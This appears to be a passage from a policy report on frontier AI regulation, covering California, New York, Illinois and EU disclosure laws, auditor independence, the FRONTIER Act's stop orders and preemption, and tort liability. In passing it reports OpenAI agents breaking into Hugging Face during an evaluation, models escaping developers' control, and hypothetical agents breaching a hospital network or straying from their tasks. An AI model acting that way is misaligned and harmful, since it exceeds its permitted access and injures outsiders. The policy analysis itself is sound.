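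Digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that, under an early draft of the bill, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the claimant could show otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

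The bill lost the presumption when it replaced private certifiers with a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have required the commission to write minimum standards for complying with California law and more advanced standards for safety. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission either. It provides only that an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore show a court a good audit, and the court can decide how much weight it deserves. This rule is sensible, but it gives developers only a weak reason to pay for an audit.

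Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the same agency. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not check their own work or audit a company if a relationship with it could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. Their report must list what they couldn't assess and any material gaps in their access, and they must keep their evidence for ten years.

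An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as their part in the audit ends.

Neither Illinois nor California deals with a more basic conflict of interest, which is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an audit costs $3 million a year. The fee can't depend on the result, but a critical auditor may lose the next four years' work, worth $12 million. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their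 pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

An AI audit involves more judgement than measuring smoke, so repeating it would be harder. But assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would be easy to copy. Illinois already collects fees from large developers to run its law, and could collect the cost of audits in the same way. The auditors could come from California's list of designated organisations, if enough of them qualify. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with more requirements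 to follow.

### Europe's duties on model providers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure.

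A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while other companies have to show compliance another way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework, as in California, but must also define in advance how much risk it will accept and hold back any model that exceeds that level. It must normally let independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but has to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore receive more information than American ones, though the public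 may receive less.

The Code's deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
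| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Framework | Public | Public | Public | To the AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
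| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but outsiders normally evaluate models |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes | General EU whistleblower rules apply |

### Choosing whom to cover

A drafter can define the companies a law covers by the computing power used to train their models, by money, or by some other feature of the company. Training compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters, or weights, by the number of tokens of training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A model a tenth of that size, trained on the same text, would take about 10^25, the European threshold.

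A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If prices halve every two years, the same training run costs about $35 million four years later. New York's original bill would have dealt with this by exempting models that cost $100 million or less to train. That may be a mistake if the cheaper model is just as dangerous. Compute thresholds also miss small models with strong abilities, such as OpenAI's o1-mini.

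A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies from some duties, but it doesn't measure danger. Under SB 53, a start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained a model with 10^27 operations would have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The threshold also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 1 January 2028.

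Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies based on their spending on AI research would cover that start-up. It would also suit duties that concern the whole company, such as security and whistleblower protection. SB 53 places the framework duty on the company, but the framework need only cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a large developer could leave out a small, capable model. A drafter could close this gap by requiring the framework to cover every model that might reach one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

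Any threshold will soon be out of date, so someone needs the power to revise it. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above that line can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. This is more flexible than a fixed number in a statute, but it relies on officials who can judge a model's capabilities. In California, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

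### Whether disclosure is enough

The main objection to the three American laws is that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A framework could satisfy SB 53 whether it calls for extra precautions once a model can help a biology student make a virus or only once a model can do the whole job alone. The objection applies less to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and keep their models adequately secure.

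A developer can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53, it could raise a danger threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework with its justification on 31 March. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, and the act does not prevent such changes. A law that makes a framework binding is therefore weaker if the company can rewrite the framework at will. Requiring developers to give 60 days' public notice before relaxing a commitment would help, and they could still tighten their rules at once.

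Companies may also write vaguer frameworks if the frameworks are binding. A company that promises 1,000 hours of testing breaks the law if it does 900, but it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate testing". New York's demand for detail discourages this only if officials reject vague documents.

Defenders of these laws reply that disclosure gives courts, investors and legislators the information they need to act. This argument is most convincing for courts. New York and Illinois don't let individuals sue for a breach of the act, but both preserve duties under other laws, including the duty of care. A developer that skipped a test it had described as essential in its own framework will struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Published frameworks can also help a claimant against a developer that promised little, because the claimant can show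 that most of the developer's rivals did more.

Investors are a weaker safeguard. They will read a framework for signs of lawsuits or delays that could cost them money, but they have little reason to worry about harm that the company will never pay for. They also won't see the most revealing documents, because all three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records laws. Secrecy makes sense when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it can also keep a developer's customers and shareholders from learning about an incident and responding to it.

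Legislators seem to build on each other's laws. Illinois added audits to the text of California's SB 53 within a year, and California passed its own laws on auditors two months later. New York's office will start publishing combined, anonymised information about incidents in 2028, and Illinois's agency will start in 2029. If those reports show that several developers lost control of a model in similar ways, legislatures will have much better grounds than they have today for requiring a specific precaution.

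So the reply justifies these laws but doesn't fully answer the objection. Courts act after the harm, and a legislature may need years to respond to a report. That delay is tolerable for ordinary failures, but for a catastrophe the information may come too late to be useful, so someone has to judge beforehand whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

### Newcomers and established firms

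Critics fear that regulation favours large firms because of fixed costs. If frameworks, reports and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.05%.

The three states' revenue thresholds spare start-ups most of this cost. Even a company with revenue just above $500 million can probably afford it, since a single training run large enough to bring the company under the law costs well over $10 million. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

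Other parts of these laws deserve more of the critics' attention. Frameworks must explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will have the most influence over what counts as best practice. New York and Illinois divide their administrative costs "pro rata" among large developers without defining the term. If it came to mean equal shares, the smallest of them would pay as much as Google. Basing the shares on revenue would be fairer. California's legislature also found that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed, so their exemption may not be permanent.

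Having several state laws raises the cost of compliance, though probably not by much. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. The second description fits these three laws better, because their main definitions are almost identical and a developer that reports within 72 hours and undergoes the Illinois audit will have done most of what all three require. A single federal law could remove the remaining duplication.

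In August 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. A large developer might want stricter rules to hold back smaller competitors, or because it wants to take more care but fears losing ground to rivals that don't, as in the two-developer game. It could have both motives, and legislators can't easily tell them apart. They would learn more by asking which companies each proposed change would burden. New duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue would fall on OpenAI itself and on established rivals such as Google and Anthropic. Lowering the revenue threshold would burden newcomers, so a legislature should ask for much stronger evidence of danger before agreeing to it.

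## Binding safety standards and powers to stop a model

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas a stronger law gives that decision to someone else. The options below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Option | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | A court, usually after harm | Whether the developer took reasonable precautions | Ordinary appeal |
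| Government-set standard | An agency, for all developers at once | Research and public comment | Court challenge to the standard |
| Testing before release | An agency that runs or oversees the tests | The model's results | Needed only if a bad result blocks release |
| Emergency order | An official or a judge, for one model | Signs of an imminent danger | Hearing or court, often while the order stays in force |
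| Licence | An agency, before the developer may act | What the developer submits to show safety | Court challenge, while the developer waits |
| Ban | The legislature | A general judgement about the technology | Constitutional challenge or a new law |

### A duty of care

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other "critical harms", and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

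The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Late amendments limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could not have exceeded 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is partly right, as o1-mini showed. The second is weak for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help design a nerve agent is dangerous wherever people use it. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

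A duty of care can adapt as safety practices improve, but a developer can't be sure in advance what a court will call reasonable. Senators have held talks on a federal duty of care. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law. Unless an official could go to court before an accident, the duty would share liability's main weakness, which is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe.

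### Standards and tests before release

An agency can remove much of this uncertainty by defining what is safe enough. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write enforceable standards. She also wants independent audits before release.

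Binding safety standards are difficult to set because nobody has settled how to measure the dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Definitions also take time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

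The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would start with testing. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As introduced in September 2025, the bill forbids developers to deploy a model without taking part but sets no standard the model must meet, so a developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the model.

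This is a sensible first step for a government that doesn't yet know what the pass mark should be, because the tests would provide data for setting one. But tests before release come too late to prevent harm that a model does while it is still inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

Some lawmakers want AI companies to keep a "kill switch", which AP describes as the ability to stop their systems if there is a breach. The National Law Review counts the AI Kill Switch Act among the bipartisan bills with a chance in the Senate. A switch works only on copies that the developer controls, so it can't stop copies run from stolen or published weights. Having a switch also doesn't settle who may order the company to use it.

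Anthropic's draft bill would give that decision to a court, which could issue an order when a model poses a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. A judge has less reason than a cabinet member to favour or punish a particular company, but probably knows less about AI. Courts can act quickly. American federal judges can already issue a restraining order for up to 14 days without first hearing the other side. The EU's AI Act gives the decision to officials instead, allowing the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

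### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models without a law written for that purpose. It relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign actors who might misuse them.

Export law can also affect business within the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there can count as an export. A developer with customers and engineers from many countries may find it hard to comply without cutting off access for Americans too.

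Defenders of the order can argue that it let the government respond to a danger without waiting for Congress. Critics can answer that export law governs who gets a technology, so it provides no test of whether a model is safe for Americans to use. Export law also exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of federal agencies, and a developer may never learn what would end the restriction. These criticisms make the stronger case for a new statute, but the defense supports one too, because if officials will stop models anyway, Congress can at least require them to give reasons and make their decisions open to appeal.

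### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt at such a statute is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

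| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
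| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed outside body continually assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The dollar figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. Summaries that give a $500 million revenue threshold probably describe an earlier version. That figure appears in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a guide from Rep. Lori Trahan's office to the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that she and Obernolte published in June.

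Because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests, a start-up that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but would put a company in the top tier if it met either test. He also criticises the rule that officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, because better algorithms could make a smaller training run just as dangerous. The clause that lets officials raise the thresholds also needs correcting, because it refers to subsections of the definitions by letter but the bill numbers them.

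The bill's definition of a critical incident improves on the one in California's law. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

### Who judges a developer's precautions

The yearly audit of a large developer covers only whether the developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the state laws let each developer set its own.

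A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would examine the company's records, staff and systems, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended corrections, and the organisation would have another seven days to say whether that response was enough.

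King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered every part of an essay question, and the assessment to judging whether the arguments are sound. He expects assessors to compete on skill and reputation. But the developer would choose and pay its assessor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, so some assessors might compete by being lenient. The main safeguard is that an assessor would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

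Under the bill, precautions are "acceptable" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test can let developers skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and an expected loss of $100 billion, which a $1 billion precaution would halve. The model would pass without the precaution, even though the precaution would prevent $50 billion in expected losses. A better test would require every precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer might include its own profits while strangers bear the risk.

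The duty to hire an assessor begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take on a client. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the first such assessor got its licence in March 2028, the duty would start in March 2029. The duty would never start if no organisation qualified for a licence.

### How the emergency power would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Only very large developers would have assessors, so warnings about other companies would have to come from incident reports, staff or members of the public.

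If the Secretary served an order on a developer on 1 March, events could run as follows.

1. The order takes effect at once. It is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
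3. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April.
4. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
5. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.
6. The developer can now sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

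Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it before a judge. The bill limits this abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks is a long time when developers are competing. A drafter could let the court hear an urgent challenge after ten days while leaving the order in force.

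The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators would face up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison probably matters more than the fine, since a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day.

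The word "imminent" may not limit the power to emergencies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of harm on the required scale. The Secretary could therefore argue that a material risk that exists today is "present", even if no disaster is near. If Congress wants the power used only in emergencies, it should require that serious harm be likely to occur before an ordinary proceeding could prevent it.

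The Secretary is also a politician, and could use a stop order as a favour to a developer's rival. House Democrats have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The bill requires written findings and notice to Congress within three days, which would make such a misuse of a stop order harder.

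Congress would also bar most of what happened in June. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. An administration could still get around the clause by citing foreign espionage as its reason for restricting the same model.

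### The rewrite

The bill as introduced has a large gap when an assessor finds that a developer's precautions are inadequate but that no disaster is imminent. The developer must describe its response, but the text doesn't plainly require it to fix the precautions.

*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a new version that would fill this gap. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Assessors would work inside the largest companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents.

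*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to develop further AI largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The new trigger is better suited to preventing disasters than to responding to them, but it gives officials much more power over ordinary business decisions, so the test for adequate precautions would matter far more than it does in the July bill.

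### Licences and bans

A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe, whereas an emergency order requires the government to show that it is dangerous. If the evidence is unclear, a model that needs a licence stays off the market. The FRONTIER Act licenses assessors but not developers. Large developers must register to operate, but the Under Secretary has no stated power to refuse a complete registration. The National Law Review reports that some Democrats favour licensing or a federal charter like a bank's, but that the party is divided on the question.

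Licensing suits dangers that may give no warning, since an emergency order works only if somebody notices the danger in time. But licensing works badly without agreed tests, because a regulator that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one must either refuse nearly everything or accept whatever the developer submits. A legislature could begin by requiring licences only for the riskiest steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that gave useful help with biological weapons in tests.

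Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. The argument for the ban relies partly on the companies' own statements. AP reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. If the danger is that high and nobody knows how to reduce it, a case-by-case system would only delay the disaster.

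A ban needs a line that a developer can recognise before crossing it. Models already beat people at many tasks, and a company may not know what a new one can do until it has trained it. A limit on training compute would be easier to enforce but would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with less compute. A permanent ban is also hard to justify, because researchers may learn to control such systems. A ban that lasts until Congress votes to lift it would offer almost the same protection and make clearer what evidence could change the decision. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

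### Stopping a safe model and releasing a dangerous one

Suppose that stopping a model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $2 billion, and that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm if left running. Stopping the model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 2%. If officials stopped models that each had exactly a 2% chance of being dangerous, 49 out of 50 of the stopped models would be safe, on average.

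A test can improve these odds. Suppose one frontier model in 50 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If officials stop every model the test flags, they will stop about five safe models for every 50 tested and will usually catch the dangerous one. Stopping the flagged models would cost about $12 billion and prevent $90 billion of expected harm.

All these figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the harm were $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the official would need a 20% chance of danger to justify the same order. Nobody knows the error rates of real tests because there are no agreed methods of evaluation, so a determined official could find numbers to support almost any decision. A law should therefore require the official to publish the numbers behind the decision.

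The case for an order can also weaken with time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous when the order begins, and that an investigation would detect the danger 80% of the time if it existed. If the investigation finds nothing in 45 days, the chance falls to about 1%, and the order should end. This supports the FRONTIER Act's design, which lets the Secretary start an order on limited evidence but requires a proper finding to continue it.

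Narrower orders cost less. The bill allows the Secretary to restrict particular uses or users, for example by limiting anonymous customers' access to help with virology. If such an order cost $50 million and prevented the same $100 billion of harm, a chance of danger above 0.05% would justify it. But delay can be worth a great deal when the developer is about to publish a model's weights because, unlike a stop order, publication can't be reversed.

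Officials don't face equal pressure to avoid stopping a safe model and to avoid allowing a dangerous one. Drug regulators are often thought too cautious, because the public blames them more for a drug that kills patients than for a good drug that arrives late. With AI, the pressure could make officials too lenient. AP reports that Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market, and a developer that loses $2 billion will complain much more loudly than people who don't know they are at risk.

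### Federal law and state law

Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which doesn't. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Republican leaders first tried to stop state AI laws without putting much in their place. Trahan recounts that the House passed a ten-year ban on these laws in 2025, that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and that an attempt to put it in a defence bill also failed. An executive order that December called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and criticised the patchwork of 50 regimes, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered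 onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order can't itself cancel a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to do that.

Trump argued, in a quote published by StateScoop, that a company can't be expected "to get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that 50 sets of rules could make America fall behind China. King adds that contradictory rules could force a company to build separate products for different states.

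Opponents of preemption reply that states act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state legislators had been a backstop on technology for two decades. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the trade-union federation, rejected any attempt to limit states' power to protect workers. King notes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption in the June draft, which would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies build models.

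Opponents of federal preemption currently have the stronger argument on disclosure, because the three state laws have nearly identical terms and none requires approval to release a model. The case for a single federal decision is much stronger for stop orders. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's order to halt training would affect everyone, and federal intelligence agencies know more about foreign threats. But this justifies preempting state stop orders only once a federal power to issue them exists.

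The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting stricter rules than its own on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but leave them free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the June draft "net-negative as written" but later called this bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

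Even so, the preemption clause has several faults that a drafter should fix.

- It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, without saying new since when. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a court could decide that laws already in force are not new.
- It has no delayed start, while the federal duty to have a safety framework begins a year after enactment. Developers might have no enforceable framework duty in between.
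- It covers all AI developers, including those too small for the federal framework and audit duties. A state couldn't fill that gap.
- It has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's, and nothing ends it if a court strikes down the federal duties.
- It doesn't mention safety standards. A state might still be able to pass something like SB 1047, although a developer would argue that the federal system leaves no room for it.

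The rewrite would change the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum by overriding only state laws that are less strict. That would remove most of these problems, but also much of what the bill offered Republicans and the industry.

### The bill after the midterm elections

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then dies, and Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

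She would do so in a friendlier House. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats could pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but it would have a much better chance of becoming law with Obernolte's name on it.

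Trump has resisted anything that might slow an industry he considers vital to competition with other countries. Trahan answers that California's law has been in force since January and the state still hosts many of the leading AI companies. That is fair evidence that a duty to publish a framework doesn't drive developers away, but weak evidence of how they would respond to a power to stop their best models, which could hurt their business far more. The administration's position is also hard to reconcile with its actions in June, when it restricted an American model while opposing binding safety rules.

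Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in ideas ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. States may act first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and no federal statute yet prevents a state from adopting a binding safety standard.

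## Liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI model can already sue under ordinary tort law. The prospect of paying damages can make a company safer without any official telling it how. Suppose a developer's coding agent has a 1-in-100 chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. If the developer expects to pay for that damage, the risk costs it an average of $20 million a year. It could halve the risk by spending $8 million on extra human review, or $3 million on software that detects when an agent strays from its task. It will choose the software, even if no regulator has thought of requiring it.

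In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for building AI policy around liability. He compares AI with climate change. Economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a flood to one power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. Liability suits AI better because a victim can often trace an injury to a particular model, while nobody can say how much danger a particular training run adds.

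### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent working for one company breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, injuring a patient. The legal standard determines what the patient must prove to hold the agent's developer liable.

| Standard | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer didn't take reasonable care, and reasonable care would have prevented the injury | Naming a precaution that the developer should have taken |
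| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Showing that software is a product and, in many US states, that a safer design was feasible |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the injury | Persuading a court or legislature to apply this standard |

Negligence is the usual standard, and Weil expects claimants to find it extremely hard to prove (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own research). The patient can't simply argue that the developer should never have released the agent, because current law doesn't treat staying out of the business as a reasonable precaution. The developer can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an AI system's independence can shield the people behind it in this way. Part of this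 argument is unavailable in California, where since January 2026 defendants can't escape liability by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. But the standard American summary of the law, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, defines a product as tangible property. Courts can extend the category to similar items, and some have begun to include chatbots.

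American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Whether AI qualifies depends on whether a court defines the activity as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do, or as using them, which hundreds of millions of people do. A legislature could settle the question by statute, and Weil thinks his proposals as a whole are more likely to succeed through legislation than through the courts.

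### Which standard rewards research

Suppose nobody knows how to prevent a failure that does $30 million of harm a year, but $10 million of research would find a way to prevent all of it for $5 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm until it finds the method, so the research pays for itself in under five months. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing as long as no reasonable precaution exists. Once it finds the method, it must spend $5 million a year on it or become liable, so the research leaves it worse off.

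This is the best argument for strict liability in a field where many safety problems remain unsolved. Weil accepts that regulation is good at spreading established practices but thinks it does little to make companies look for new ones. Trout adds that courts in practice often judge reasonable care by what the industry already does, so an industry can limit its liability by keeping its standards low. However, the argument assumes that victims sue and that the company can pay, and strict liability doesn't reward a developer for the harm that its discovery prevents at rival companies.

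Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. A model that helps to discover medicines benefits many people who never pay its developer, and a company that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may innovate too little. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly instead of letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause others. This is sound economics, but it requires a legislature to pass both measures, and strict liability without the subsidy could discourage the development of useful models.

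Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection seems stronger for everyday injuries, which health insurance often covers already, than for a catastrophe that no household can insure against.

### A catastrophe larger than the company

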